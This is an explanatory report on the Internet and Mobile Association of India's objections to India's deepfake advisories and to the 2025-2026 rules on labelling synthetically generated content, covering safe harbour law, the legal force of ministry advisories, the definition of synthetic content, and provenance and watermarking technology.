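# IAMAI's positions on India's deepfake advisories and synthetic-content rules

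## IAMAI and India's rules for online platforms

The Internet and Mobile Association of India (IAMAI) is the industry body that presents the views of Indian and foreign internet companies on regulation to the Indian government. Since late 2023 the government has been trying to regulate deepfakes, which are video, images and audio that software has made or altered so that a real person seems to say or do something they never did. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), which writes and administers India's rules for online platforms, first sent the platforms letters. In October 2025 it published draft rules on "synthetically generated information" (SGI), its term for content that a computer has made or altered so that it appears real. IAMAI told the ministry that the draft was "unimplementable". A revised version became law anyway in February 2026, and the ministry proposed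 more changes that spring.

Most of the argument is about platforms' legal immunity for what their users post. A platform in India normally has this immunity, but only while it follows the ministry's rules. Each new duty therefore adds a way to lose it, so companies dispute wording that looks minor to outsiders.

### Who IAMAI speaks for

IAMAI puts its membership at 540, a mix of Indian companies, multinationals and start-ups. That is 30 more than in 2022-23, when the association passed 500 members for the first time, according to IAMAI's *Our Leadership*. *Draft deepfake rules not practical* (Sharma, 2025) names Google, Meta, WhatsApp, Snapchat, Reddit, Amazon, Apple, Netflix and Airbnb as members, alongside Indian firms such as Jio, Airtel, Zomato, Ola and Groww. The BBC and the newspaper Dainik Jagran also belong. Only a handful of members run services where strangers post videos for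 each other to watch, and deepfake rules affect those members most.

IAMAI's members elect a 24-seat Governing Council every two years, with one vote each regardless of size, and the council sets the association's strategy. Executives of payments, lending and other financial firms hold 15 of the 24 seats, according to IAMAI's list. Nobody from Google or Meta sits on the council, and Amazon's representative runs the company's payments business.

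A Public Policy Committee does the detailed work on subjects such as data policy and platform liability. In January 2025, IAMAI brought in lawyers from six firms to take members through data-protection rules, and the committee then held its own webinar. Sharma reports that the association held several consultations on the SGI draft before it wrote anything. Under a resolution the council adopted between 2021 and 2023, if members disagree, IAMAI seeks the widest possible consensus, argues the majority's view, and gives "due weightage" to contrary views from significant minorities.

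Members disagreed publicly around the time of that resolution. Inc42's *Startup vs Big Tech* describes Indian start-ups "raging a war" against the influence of large technology companies inside the association. In the 2023 election, 83 members stood for the 24 council seats, and Big Tech won none. CEO Insights India's *M N Srinivasu Elected as Chairman of IAMAI* records that Harsh Jain, co-founder of the fantasy-sports company Dream11, replaced Sanjay Gupta, Google's country manager, as chair. Srinivasu, co-founder of the payments company BillDesk, followed Jain in 2025. In March 2024 the association condemned Google, one of its own members, for removing apps from its store. IAMAI's *Media* page lists three statements against the removals in three days.

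So it would be wrong to treat IAMAI as a front for Google and Meta. The app-store dispute set companies that sell through a store against the company that owns it. But members are much less divided over liability for users' posts, since any firm that hosts other people's material gains from immunity. Press accounts of IAMAI's deepfake submission mention no dissent among members.

### How safe harbour works

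Suppose a user uploads a doctored video in which a shopkeeper appears to confess to fraud. The shopkeeper can sue the user, if anyone can find the user. Whether the shopkeeper can also go after the platform depends on section 79 of the Information Technology Act, 2000 (the IT Act), which lawyers call the "safe harbour". The platform escapes liability on these conditions:

1. It is only carrying someone else's material. Either its role stops at providing the system, or it did not start the transmission, choose who receives it, or select or alter the content.
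2. It has met its "due diligence" duties, which MeitY sets out in the Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules, 2021, or IT Rules for short.
3. It did not conspire in the unlawful act, abet it or induce it.
4. It removes the material promptly once it has "actual knowledge" that someone is using it to break the law.

Due diligence is mostly routine administration. A platform must publish terms of use that forbid unlawful content, remind users of them, appoint someone to receive complaints and act on those complaints within set times. It must also keep registration details and records of removed content, by default for 180 days. MeitY can add to these duties by amending the rules, as it did in the 2025 and 2026 drafts.

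Mondaq's *2025 IT Rules Amendment* explains that a platform has "actual knowledge" only when it receives a court order or a government notification. An email from the shopkeeper is not enough, although the platform must still handle it as a complaint. Since 15 November 2025, only senior officers, at joint secretary level or above on the government side, can send such a notification. The narrow reading of "actual knowledge" goes back to a 2015 Supreme Court judgment, *Shreya Singhal v Union of India*. IAMAI credits its own writ petition for the ruling on section 79, though other petitioners brought the lead case.

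The reading matters to platforms, some with hundreds of millions of users, because it lets them wait for someone with authority to say that a video is unlawful instead of judging legality themselves. The October 2025 draft conflicted with this by proposing that the largest platforms check, unprompted, whether users had told the truth about how they made their posts.

In August 2026 the junior minister L. Murugan told Parliament that a platform that fails to comply loses its exemption and faces action or prosecution under whatever other law applies, according to Prokerala's *Govt to ensure internet remain free from obscene content, deepfakes* (2026). Losing safe harbour takes away a defence, but it does not impose a fine or make the platform guilty of anything. The shopkeeper would still have to prove defamation, and a prosecutor would still have to prove an offence. That may be a modest risk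 for one video, but the rules have force because a service that carries millions of uploads a day could have to defend each one on its merits.

The conditions for safe harbour can conflict. A platform that removes or labels users' posts on its own initiative may appear to be selecting or altering content, and so might lose the protection. The October draft tried to address this with a clause that lets a platform keep its safe harbour when it removes material, including synthetic content, in good faith.

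### Which companies the rules cover

Section 79 protects "intermediaries", a category much broader than social media. It covers anyone who receives, stores or sends electronic records on behalf of another person, or provides a service related to those records. The law firm Freshfields (2026) lists telecom operators, web hosts, search engines, online marketplaces and payment sites as examples. This breadth helps explain why an association run largely by payments executives has a committee working on safe harbour.

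It is disputed which services meet the definition of an intermediary. In September 2026 the government questioned whether Meta counts as one for the advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre questions Meta's 'intermediary' status over Facebook, Instagram ads* (2026). Generative AI services are even harder to classify. SFLC.in, an Indian digital-rights group, argues in its *Comments on the Draft Amendments to the IT Rules, 2021* that a service which produces content from a user's prompt does more than host or transmit it, and so falls outside both the definition and the IT Rules. The government has not accepted this as a general rule. It told Parliament in July 2026 that the answer depends on what the particular service does, according to ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026). If SFLC.in is right, the companies whose tools make deepfakes would have no safe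 harbour to lose, so rules that work by threatening to remove it would have little effect on them.

An intermediary's duties also depend on its size. A social media service with more than five million registered users in India is a "significant social media intermediary" (SSMI) and has extra duties. For instance, it must employ a chief compliance officer who lives in India and can be held personally liable for certain failures. A web host or payments company is an ordinary intermediary however many customers it has, because it is not a social network. The October 2025 draft kept the two tiers. Nishith Desai Associates' *Proposed Rules for AI Generated Content Amid Deepfake Concerns* notes that the draft required only SSMIs to collect and verify users' declarations about synthetic content.

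### Acts, rules and advisories

MeitY has used instruments of quite different legal weight against deepfakes, and IAMAI's objections make sense only with the differences in view.

Section 79 is part of an Act of Parliament, so only Parliament can amend it. The government is considering amendments that could make platforms liable for content their algorithms promote, according to Business Standard's *Govt weighs removing 'blanket protection' for social media platforms* (2026).

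A rule is also law, but the ministry makes it under a power that the Act delegates. MeitY normally publishes a draft, takes comments and then "notifies" the final text in the official gazette. AZB & Partners' *MeitY Proposes New Media Labelling obligations under Intermediary Rules* (2025) places the October 2025 draft in this category. A court can strike down a rule that goes further than its parent Act allows. SFLC.in raises this kind of objection about AI services, arguing that a ministry cannot widen the meaning of "intermediary" by rule when Parliament fixed that meaning in the Act.

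An advisory is a letter in which MeitY tells intermediaries how it expects them to comply. The ministry can issue one without publishing a draft, holding a consultation or notifying it in the gazette. The practice continues, and Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026) covers an advisory, reported on 2 December, that calls on platforms to share government takedown notices with the affected users. Whether a platform risks anything by ignoring an advisory is contested, and the ministry's draft of March 2026 would settle the question by making compliance with advisories a condition of safe harbour.

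The main events run as follows.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November and December 2023 | MeitY sends platforms advisories on deepfakes |
| 22 October 2025 | MeitY publishes the draft SGI rules, with comments due by 6 November |
| 13 November 2025 | Extended deadline for comments; IAMAI files its submission |
| 10 February 2026 | MeitY notifies the final SGI rules |
| 20 February 2026 | The final rules take effect |
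| 30 March 2026 | MeitY publishes a draft second amendment |
| 21 April 2026 | MeitY adds a further proposal and extends the comment period |
| 7 May 2026 | Deadline for replies from IAMAI and others |

The ministry gave the industry 22 days, including an extension, to comment on the October draft, and then ten days to comply with the final rules. In its *Explainer on India's 2026 Amendments to the IT Rules* (2026), CCIA, an American technology trade association, objects to the ten-day deadline and to the addition of substantial obligations that it says were not in the draft, including much shorter times for removing content of every kind. CCIA represents companies with an interest in making these objections. IAMAI's November submission responded to the draft, so it could not have addressed duties that first appeared in February.

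The consultation on the second amendment was longer and busier. Mondaq reports that IAMAI attended a meeting with the ministry on 7 April, together with Meta, Google, Snapchat, ShareChat and the software industry body NASSCOM. According to ThePrint's *Govt to notify amendments to IT Rules by May-end* (2026), an official said that between 4,000 and 7,000 emails had come in and that the final text would follow within days. The text did not appear in that time, and in late August the ministry was still deciding whether to notify the clause on advisories separately, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026).

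### The November 2025 submission

IAMAI submitted 11 pages of comments on the October draft late on the evening of 13 November 2025, the ministry's deadline. Hindustan Times saw a copy, and Business Standard and the Financial Express also reported on it. IAMAI has published only a summary of a few lines, in the November issue of its newsletter, *Samachar* (2025). The summary gives two of the arguments, that the definition of SGI was too broad and that existing law already offered enough protection. IAMAI described the second position as consistent with MeitY's own AI governance guidelines.

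The association's media page lists newspaper headlines about the submission but not its full text, so the document is known through press reports and the newsletter. These sources establish the main objections, several in IAMAI's own words, but do not show how much evidence supported each one.

IAMAI said the draft was "unimplementable and would undoubtedly result in large-scale disruptions" to parts of India's digital economy. *AI content norms unimplementable* (Aryan, 2025), the fullest account, reports that IAMAI called the definition "vague and highly subjective" and mandatory labels "premature", and urged the ministry to police unlawful content regardless of the technology behind it. Financial Express' *IAMAI flags 'overreach' risk in draft AI labelling rules* (2025) stresses over-regulation and overlap with existing laws. Sharma also reports the claim that checking users' declarations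 on every post is neither technically feasible nor legally sound. A person close to IAMAI told Sharma that this duty was the biggest worry for the large social media companies. IAMAI's position clearly reflects the concerns of Google and Meta, although its elected council may have no one from either company.

The reported arguments only partly support the word "unimplementable". A duty to verify every declaration cannot work as written if no one can reliably verify one. Overlap with existing law doesn't make a rule unimplementable, since a company can obey two rules that require the same thing, though with some cost and confusion. A vague definition is an intermediate case, because companies can comply by labelling far too much. Aryan's report quotes no cost estimate or test result for the "large-scale disruptions", though the 11 pages may contain some.

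MeitY did not accept the verdict. The rules it notified in February require labels, embedded data about a file's origin and automated verification by platforms, as the human-rights group WITNESS explains in *India's Synthetic Media Rules Build Enforcement on the Wrong Foundation*. They exempt good-faith editing such as routine enhancement and colour correction, which IAMAI had warned the draft would cover.

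## The 2023 deepfake advisories and their legal force

In November 2023 a manipulated video of the actress Rashmika Mandanna spread across Indian social media, and she publicly denounced it. Other fakes imitated celebrities and politicians. Prime Minister Narendra Modi voiced concern about deepfakes that month, and the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced plans for regulations aimed specifically at them, according to JURIST's *India government issues advisory to combat deepfakes on social media platforms*. MeitY relied on letters and meetings for nearly two years before it published a draft.

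MeitY sent platforms a first advisory on deepfakes in November and another on 26 December. It also held several "Digital India Dialogues" with leading social media platforms, where it warned them that they could be prosecuted over prohibited content, including deepfakes. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior IT minister, told the lower house of Parliament about these meetings in a written answer, MeitY's *Action Against Deepfakes* (2024), which does not give their dates or name the companies.

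### What the December advisory required

JURIST reports that the ministry did not release the full letter at the time. The letter's main terms appear in Chandrasekhar's answer and in MeitY's *Issue of Deepfakes in India* (2024), a second answer given to the upper house two days later. Both answers present their lists as partial.

The advisory went to all intermediaries and centred on rule 3(1)(b) of the IT Rules, which names eleven kinds of content that users may not post. The relevant kinds for deepfakes are misinformation and content that impersonates another person. The letter told intermediaries to:

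- tell users what the rule prohibits when they first register and in regular reminders, "in particular, at every instance of login"
- warn users of the criminal penalties for breaking it
- state in their terms of service that they must report legal violations to the police
- identify and remove misinformation and impersonation, including deepfakes
- let victims, or anyone acting for them, report violations easily, including from inside the app
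- obey the Grievance Appellate Committees, which hear users' appeals against platforms' decisions on complaints
- take "additional measures" to keep out advertisements for illegal loan and betting apps

Chandrasekhar also reminded Parliament of the deadlines then in force. A platform had 36 hours to remove prohibited content after a court order or government notice, and 72 hours to resolve an ordinary user complaint. It had 24 hours if a person complained of nudity, impersonation or an "artificially morphed" image of themselves. So the shopkeeper in the doctored confession video already had a fairly quick remedy without a court order.

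MeitY presented the letter as a reminder of existing duties, and most of it was. The login reminder is harder to justify as an existing duty, because the IT Rules of the time asked platforms to remind users of their terms at least once a year. Most people stay logged in on their phones, however, so the practical difference may be smaller than it seems. The item on loan and betting advertisements is unrelated to deepfakes, and "additional measures" suggests steps beyond what platforms were already taking. The instruction to "identify" deepfakes is also hard to reconcile with a system in which platforms mostly wait for a complaint or an order, although JURIST describes the letter as asking only for "reasonable efforts" to prevent such content.

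### Whether platforms had to obey

The ministry said an intermediary that failed to comply would lose its section 79 protection "automatically". In his second answer, Chandrasekhar added that MeitY was monitoring compliance with the IT Rules and also with the directions in the advisory, as if the two were separate obligations.

But no rule required platforms to follow an advisory to keep safe harbour. ThePrint's *Comply or lose safe harbour* (2026) points out that platforms could contest an advisory or delay acting on it without any defined statutory consequence. The law firm JSA (2026) describes the force of such advisories as "reputational pressure".

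Both descriptions can be true, because an advisory can state the law correctly without being law itself. A platform that left a deepfake up for a week after the victim complained had broken the 24-hour rule and risked losing safe harbour, whether or not MeitY had written to it. If a platform removed deepfakes on time but skipped the login reminders, it had disobeyed only the advisory and could have told a court, with good reason, that it had met every duty in the rules. "Automatically" is too strong in either case, because a platform finds out whether it still has safe harbour only when someone sues or prosecutes it.

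IAMAI's position in 2023 is unclear. There is no known public statement or submission by the association on the 2023 letters, and neither of the ministry's answers mentions it, nor does JURIST. Some of its members probably attended the dialogues, since they run the country's largest social networks, but neither their attendance nor IAMAI's later arguments are evidence of whether it welcomed the advisories, objected to them or stayed silent at the time.

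### IAMAI's argument that existing law is enough

By November 2025, IAMAI had argued in its submission on the draft SGI rules that existing law already covers all aspects of synthetic content, Aryan reports. It cited the IT Act, the IT Rules and the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, the criminal code that replaced the Indian Penal Code in 2024. IAMAI said a separate clause on SGI could "expand or duplicate obligations" and leave companies less sure what due diligence means. It asked the ministry to stay "technology-neutral", which means requiring platforms to remove unlawful content however it was made.

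The best evidence for this view is MeitY's statement to Parliament in February 2024 that deepfakes were "another form of misinformation powered by AI" and that the IT Rules already prohibited them. MeitY also cited section 469 of the old penal code, which punishes forgery meant to harm someone's reputation. IAMAI said much the same thing 21 months later.

A technology-neutral rule against impersonation also has the advantage of covering both deepfakes and human impersonators. An impersonator with a similar face and voice could do the shopkeeper as much damage as software could, but a rule about synthetic content would not cover the impersonator's video.

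IAMAI's argument concerns unlawful content, while much of the October 2025 draft concerned disclosure. The laws on IAMAI's list prohibit certain material and provide for removal or punishment afterwards, but they did not require anyone to tell viewers that a video was synthetic. A 24-hour removal rule does not help someone who sees the fake confession on its first evening, before the shopkeeper has complained. A realistic but invented street scene may break no law, though viewers could still want to know that it never happened. Even if existing law was enough to punish harmful deepfakes, as IAMAI argued, it may not have been enough to make them recognisable.

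MeitY had also left open the option of new rules. From November 2023, Vaishnaw was planning new regulations, and JURIST reports that the government said it would amend the IT Rules "if and when required". The 2025 draft was therefore less of a reversal than it appears from the advisories alone.

In April 2026, with the labelling rules already in force, the ministry's top civil servant, S. Krishnan, called the surge in deepfakes a "scale challenge" for regulators, according to Indian Television's *IT Rules tweaks are clarificatory, not expansion of powers*. If fakes are easy to make and victims have to complain about them one at a time, existing law can prohibit every fake and still fail most victims. IAMAI's appeal to existing law does not address this problem. Its claim that labelling technology is not yet reliable is a better reply, because a large volume of fakes does not justify adopting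 a tool that does not work.

### Draft rule 3(4)

On 30 March 2026 MeitY proposed a rule that would settle whether its advisories were legally binding. Draft rule 3(4) would require intermediaries to follow the ministry's advisories, guidelines and codes of practice, as well as its formal orders and directions, on how to carry out or interpret their duties. Compliance would form part of due diligence, so a platform that ignored an advisory could lose its safe harbour.

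The draft text, published with MeitY's *Inviting feedback/comments of stakeholders on the Draft amendments* (2026), sets some limits. Each instrument must:

1. be in writing
2. name the statutory provision or other legal basis on which it rests
3. say which intermediaries it covers and what they have to do
4. be consistent with the IT Act and the IT Rules

These would be an improvement on an advisory with no stated legal basis. But the draft does not require the ministry to consult anyone first, publish the instrument or allow time to comply. ThePrint notes that a direction can also take effect without a judge's approval.

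The requirement of consistency also limits MeitY less than it appears to. A reminder at every login adds to a rule requiring at least one a year without contradicting it. If MeitY reissued the December 2023 letter under rule 3(4) and cited the right provision, the login reminder could become a condition of immunity even though no rule mentions logins. A platform could reply that this goes beyond implementing or interpreting an existing duty, and JSA thinks an overreaching direction could be challenged under Article 226 of the Constitution, which lets people take the government to a High Court.

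Few platforms would want to bring that test case. Unless the court suspended the direction, the company would have to comply during the case or risk losing its immunity. The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital-rights group, warned that the result would be "over-compliance and over-censorship", according to ThePrint's *Meity moots IT rules tweaks to mandate platforms' compliance with advisories, SOPs* (2026). The incentives make this prediction plausible, because a platform gains very little by defending one user's post and could lose immunity that it needs in many other cases.

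### Whether the rule bypasses Parliament

The main legal objection is that rule 3(4) would let MeitY make binding law without Parliament seeing it. When MeitY makes a rule, section 87(3) of the IT Act requires it to lay the text before Parliament, where the two houses can agree to modify or annul it. Advisories don't go through this process. SFLC.in's *Comments on the Draft IT Second Amendment Rules, 2026* (2026) argues that the draft could therefore bypass this safeguard. The Constitution allows the state to restrict speech only by "law", and SFLC.in cites the Supreme Court's judgment in *Bijoe Emmanuel v State of Kerala* for the principle that executive instructions without statutory force do not count as law.

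The Centre for Communication Governance (CCG) at National Law University Delhi agrees about Parliament and adds that the proposal exceeds the ministry's rule-making power under section 87. The digital-rights organisation Access Now (2026) argues that changes this substantial belong in primary legislation, if anywhere.

*IT Rules tweaks are clarificatory, not expansion of powers* reports that companies also questioned whether advisories could become binding without explicit legislative backing. The article does not name IAMAI, which attended the ministry's 7 April meeting on the draft, so it is uncertain whether the association put the objection in the same terms. Because MeitY promised not to disclose the comments it received, the digital-rights groups' submissions are the fullest public versions of the argument.

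The ministry could answer that rule 3(4) would itself go before Parliament, and that any later advisory would draw its force from that rule. But Parliament would then be approving a power to issue instructions without knowing what the instructions will say. This matters much more for an advisory that tells platforms what to label or remove than for one that explains how to file a form. MeitY's parallel idea of ending safe harbour for platforms that rank content by algorithm would need Parliament's approval, according to Free Press Journal's *Clash With Big Tech*. With rule 3(4) in force, the ministry could add conditions to the same immunity by issuing an advisory.

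Krishnan responded in ThePrint's *MeitY secretary says every social media user posting on current affairs* (2026) that intermediaries themselves had asked whether advisories were binding, and that the draft only clarifies the position without changing it: "The intent is that it always existed." The ministry also planned to compile its advisories into a single document and drop anything inconsistent. Industry had asked for this consolidation, and Krishnan called it "a reasonable request", according to Rediff's *IT Rule Changes* (2026).

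A single document would be useful, since companies can hardly comply with letters they have to hunt for. The rest of the reply is less convincing. Asking whether a letter is binding is not a request to make it so. MeitY calls the amendments "clarificatory and procedural", but the same notice says they aim to "strengthen enforceability of Ministry directions", which would hardly be necessary if the directions had always been enforceable. The Global Network Initiative, a coalition of technology companies and human-rights groups, also rejects MeitY's description and calls the changes substantive in its *GNI Statement on India's Draft IT Amendment Rules 2026* (2026).

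Krishnan is right about advisories that only repeat the rules, because platforms must follow those rules anyway. But some advisories add requests, as the December 2023 letter did with login reminders, and rule 3(4) would make complying with those requests a condition of immunity.

### Advisories in late 2026

According to Hindustan Times, MeitY was considering in August 2026 whether to notify the rule on advisories separately from the proposal to bring ordinary users' posts about news and current affairs under the regime for news publishers. Rediff links much of the public outcry to that proposal. No report of a separate notification had turned up by early December, and it is unconfirmed whether MeitY has gone ahead.

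The ministry has kept sending advisories, and their legal force matters to users as well as companies. In October, ahead of planned protests, MeitY urged platforms to act quickly on misleading content and to add labels and context, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY urges platforms to act quickly on misleading content amid protests* (2026). Critics of rule 3(4) would worry about such a letter because a platform afraid of losing its immunity might remove lawful criticism of the government along with the fakes.

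The December advisory on sharing takedown notices would help users learn what violation the government alleges. According to Hindustan Times, the advisory leaves out blocking orders under section 69A, a separate power in the IT Act. If rule 3(4) were in force and the advisory met its conditions, platforms that didn't share the notices with those users would risk their safe harbour. Binding advisories could protect speech as well as restrict it, but the ministry would decide which, and it could withdraw the protection with another advisory.

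MeitY has also promised a consultation paper on AI, which would let IAMAI argue for technology-neutral law before the ministry had written a draft. Vaishnaw said on 8 October that the paper would come out within a month. On 6 December it was still delayed, and the ministry cited developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

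## What counts as synthetic content and how it must be labelled

Every duty in the SGI rules depends on whether content counts as synthetically generated information (SGI). The definition MeitY proposed in October 2025 would have covered a large share of what people post. MeitY's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2025* (2025) defined SGI as any information "artificially or algorithmically created, generated, modified or altered using a computer resource" so that it "reasonably appears to be authentic or true".

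Under that definition, content was synthetic if a computer had made or changed it and the result looked genuine. Most photographs that people edit before posting meet both conditions. The definition did not mention artificial intelligence, deception or harm.

### IAMAI's objection to the draft definition

Aryan reports that IAMAI told the ministry the definition "would sweep in routine, good-faith image, audio-visual and text editing" common in journalism, advertising and education. Its examples were a colour-corrected photograph and an audio track with background noise removed. Both seem authentic to an ordinary person without misleading anyone in a way that matters.

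Suppose a photographer takes a portrait of a shopkeeper and uses software to warm the colours. The portrait is still authentic, but it counted as synthetically generated information (SGI) under the draft rules because software had altered it and it looked authentic. The editing app would have had to label it.

IAMAI also mentioned satire, which is a weaker example. The association correctly pointed out that parody and stylised work can look inauthentic on purpose without any risk of deceiving people. But a cartoon that looks like a cartoon fails the draft's second test, so the draft would not have covered it. The draft was a problem for realistic satire, such as a believable video of a minister singing a film song. WITNESS warned that the draft could lead to takedowns that stifle satire, journalism and the arts.

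IAMAI also called the definition "vague", which is different from too broad. Courts routinely apply tests of what is reasonable, so the word "reasonably" alone hardly makes a rule unworkable, though the test is harder for a platform that must use software to apply it to millions of posts. But the portrait plainly meets the definition, and a clearer word would not change that, so breadth was the bigger defect.

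Groups with no stake in platforms also found the draft too broad. SFLC.in objected that it covered every case where a computer had any role in making or changing content. Law School Policy Review (2025) listed colour grading, filters and AI-assisted writing among the things the draft could cover.

### The February 2026 definition

MeitY narrowed the definition considerably. Under MeitY's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026* (2026), content is SGI only if it meets all of these conditions:

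1. It is audio, visual or audio-visual.
2. Someone has created or altered it artificially or algorithmically with a computer.
3. It appears "real, authentic or true".
4. It depicts a person or event in a way that is, or that people are likely to perceive as, "indistinguishable from a natural person or real-world event".

The ministry then added exclusions, none of which was in the draft, as JSA's *Amendments to the 2021 intermediary rules* (2026) points out. They cover:

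- routine or good-faith editing, such as colour adjustment, noise reduction and compression, if it does not materially change the substance, context or meaning
- routine or good-faith preparation of documents, presentations, teaching materials and research, including hypothetical or illustrative content, if it does not produce a false document or false electronic record
- use of a computer solely to improve things like accessibility, clarity, translation or searchability, if it does not alter any material part of the original

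The two versions treat common examples as follows.

| Example | October 2025 draft | February 2026 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Colour-corrected photograph | SGI, needs a label | Excluded, unless the correction changes the meaning |
| Denoised audio track | SGI, needs a label | Excluded on the same condition |
| Obvious cartoon | Not SGI | Not SGI |
| Face-swap video | SGI, needs a label | SGI, and prohibited if likely to deceive, otherwise labelled |
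| AI-written news article | SGI if it appears true | Not SGI |

The portrait of the shopkeeper still meets all four conditions in the February text, since it is an altered picture that shows a real person realistically. Only the exclusion for editing exempts it, and that exclusion depends heavily on how "materially" is read. Darkening a daytime photograph until it seems to show a crime at night is also colour adjustment, but it would not qualify for the exclusion because it changes what the picture means.

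A video that puts the shopkeeper's face on an actor confessing to fraud counts as SGI under both the October draft and the February rules, because the swap is not a routine edit. The draft would have required a label. The February rules instead prohibit SGI that misrepresents a person's identity, words or conduct "in a manner that is likely to deceive", and services must take reasonable technical measures to stop users making or sharing it. The labelling requirement now applies to SGI outside the prohibited categories, such as a face swap that an actor has agreed to for an obvious joke.

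Nanda (2026), in *Regulating Artificially Generated Media*, argues that this threshold is low and subjective, because it requires a likelihood of deception but no harm, and realistic work can be artistic or satirical. Labels complicate the test further, since the minister's film song might deceive people only if it is unlabelled. The prohibition applies first, and the rules require a label only for content that is not prohibited, so a company judging the risk of deception has to guess whether to take its own label into account.

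### Cases the new definition leaves unclear

The FAQ in MeitY's *IT Act & Rules*, which is not legally binding, classes voice cloning as SGI but excludes translations. A dubbing tool that makes a Tamil speaker's own voice speak Hindi both translates the speech and clones the voice. The translation exclusion probably does not cover it, because the tool generates new speech and may also redraw the speaker's lips. This matters because the ministry counts multilingual content among the main benefits of synthetic media, according to Vikaspedia's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026*.

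History teachers have a similar problem. The FAQ gives a realistic AI reconstruction of an event as an example of SGI but says that teaching materials with illustrative content are exempt, so a lifelike reconstruction of the 1947 Partition for a classroom fits both descriptions. The wording of the rule favours exempting the clip, provided the lesson doesn't produce a false record, but a platform that sees the clip without the lesson can't easily tell whether the exemption applies.

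The definition also leaves some content out, because it covers only depictions of a person or an event. An AI-generated photograph of a hotel room that does not exist shows neither, so it seems to need no label, although a customer might well want one. An invented model in a clothing advertisement does need a label, even though she resembles nobody, because viewers would take her for a real person. IAMAI had named advertising as one of the fields at risk, and the final rules do not exclude it.

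### Whether text is covered

The October draft covered text, because it applied to "information" of any kind. Lawyers disagree about whether the final version does. The Global Advertising Lawyers Alliance (2026) includes AI-generated text in its account of synthetically generated information (SGI), while Freshfields says text is not covered.

The gazette text supports Freshfields' reading. SGI must be "audio, visual or audio-visual information", and the rules define that phrase with a list of images, photographs, graphics, video, sound recordings and other content of the same kinds. Plain text is not on the list. MeitY's *Corrigenda* (2026), published on 26 February, corrected references to the criminal codes and did not change this definition.

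JSA takes an intermediate position, suggesting that the rules might cover text-only output if it creates a false document. That is hard to reconcile with the structure of the rules. They prohibit SGI that results in a false document, but the prohibition applies only to content that is already SGI. A false document also doesn't qualify for the exclusion for paperwork, but losing that exclusion doesn't make it SGI if the main definition doesn't cover it.

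So a chatbot's invented news story about the shopkeeper needs no label, though it may still be unlawful misinformation, which platforms already had to deal with before the synthetic-content rules. A screenshot of the story is an image, so it meets the first condition, but it would also have to depict a person or event realistically. That requirement is hard to reconcile with the ministry's FAQ, which lists fabricated official letters as prohibited SGI. A fake identity card with a face on it easily fits the definition, but a forged letter fits much less well because it portrays neither a person nor an event.

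### The 10% rule

The draft also required services that offered tools for making or altering content to ensure that the label covered at least 10% of the visual display or, for audio, the first 10% of the running time.

On a vertical phone video of 1080 by 1920 pixels, the label would have taken up a full-width strip 192 pixels high, or a square about 455 pixels on each side. The audio disclosure would have run for the first three seconds of a 30-second clip and the first six minutes of an hour-long podcast.

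With a fixed number, a company can measure whether it complies, and it can't meet its duty with a pale grey tag in a corner. But the size of the label depended on the size of the content, not on how likely the content was to fool anyone. Combined with the draft's definition, this meant that a photographer who warmed up the colours of a portrait could have to cover a tenth of it with a label.

It is unclear whether IAMAI objected to the 10% figure. In the passages Aryan quotes, IAMAI calls labelling in general "premature" and does not mention the figure, though the full submission may. Nanda made the criticism that the figure had "no real nexus" to its purpose, and JSA says NASSCOM raised over-breadth and technical feasibility with MeitY. JSA thinks such feedback probably led MeitY to drop the figure, but that does not show whose feedback it was.

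The February rules require a prominent label that is "easily noticeable and adequately perceivable". Audio needs a "prominently prefixed" spoken or audible disclosure, meaning one at the start. There is no minimum length, so the podcast no longer needs a six-minute disclosure. Nanda calls this a significant improvement. But it also replaces a measurable standard with a matter of opinion, so a company that designs a discreet label won't know whether it is prominent enough until someone challenges it.

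The final label duty is heavier than the draft's in two other ways. The draft let a service use either a label or a visible identifier, while the final version requires both a visible label and embedded data. The draft's rule applied to services that help people create or alter synthetic content, and the final rule adds those that help people publish, transmit or share it. Most large social networks would have been under the separate declaration and labelling duty anyway, but the wider wording could cover smaller hosts and messaging services that have no creation tools.

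### The metadata duty

The embedded data must be "permanent metadata" or another suitable way of recording provenance (where a file came from), and it must include a unique identifier for the intermediary's tool that made or changed the content. MeitY added a limit that wasn't in the draft, requiring this data only "to the extent technically feasible". In the gazette, that phrase applies only to the embedded data, so a company can't cite it as a reason to omit the visible label.

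The phrase is also absent from the next clause, which forbids intermediaries from enabling anyone to remove or suppress the label or the metadata. The FAQ gives "remove watermark" and "export without metadata" buttons as examples. It is less clear whether a platform breaks the clause when its own software strips the metadata while shrinking an uploaded video. Because the duty to embed data applies only where feasible, the better reading may be that some loss is allowed, but the clause does not state this.

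### Whether the labelling technology is ready

IAMAI's main argument against the label was that the technology is not yet "reliable, interoperable, or privacy-preserving".

The first is an embedded credential. The best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), and it works roughly like this:

1. When a tool makes or edits a file, it writes a record of what it did.
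2. It calculates a hash, a short string of characters that acts as a fingerprint of the content, and puts it in the record.
3. It signs the record with a secret cryptographic key.
4. Anyone with suitable software can then check the signature and recalculate the hash. If someone has changed the content or the record since, the check fails.

A credential is hard to forge but easy to lose. When a platform compresses or resizes a video, it creates a new file, which loses the credential unless the platform carries it over and signs the new version. A screen recording never contains the original credential. A missing credential doesn't show that content is synthetic, because many genuine photographs have none.

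The second method is an invisible watermark. The generator changes pixels or sound waves slightly, in a pattern that people don't notice but a matching detector can find. Because the pattern is in the content itself, it can survive compression or a screenshot that would destroy metadata. But heavy cropping, repeated editing or a deliberate attack can weaken it, and a detector built for one company's watermark may not recognise another's.

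IAMAI has a good case on reliability where a platform receives a file from somewhere else. If the fake confession arrives as a recording of a recording, there may be nothing left for the platform to detect. The argument is much weaker for the company whose tool made the video, because that company already knows the output is synthetic and can label it before the user downloads it. The October draft applied the 10% label requirement to these tools. Google and Meta run both generators and platforms, so they fall into both groups.

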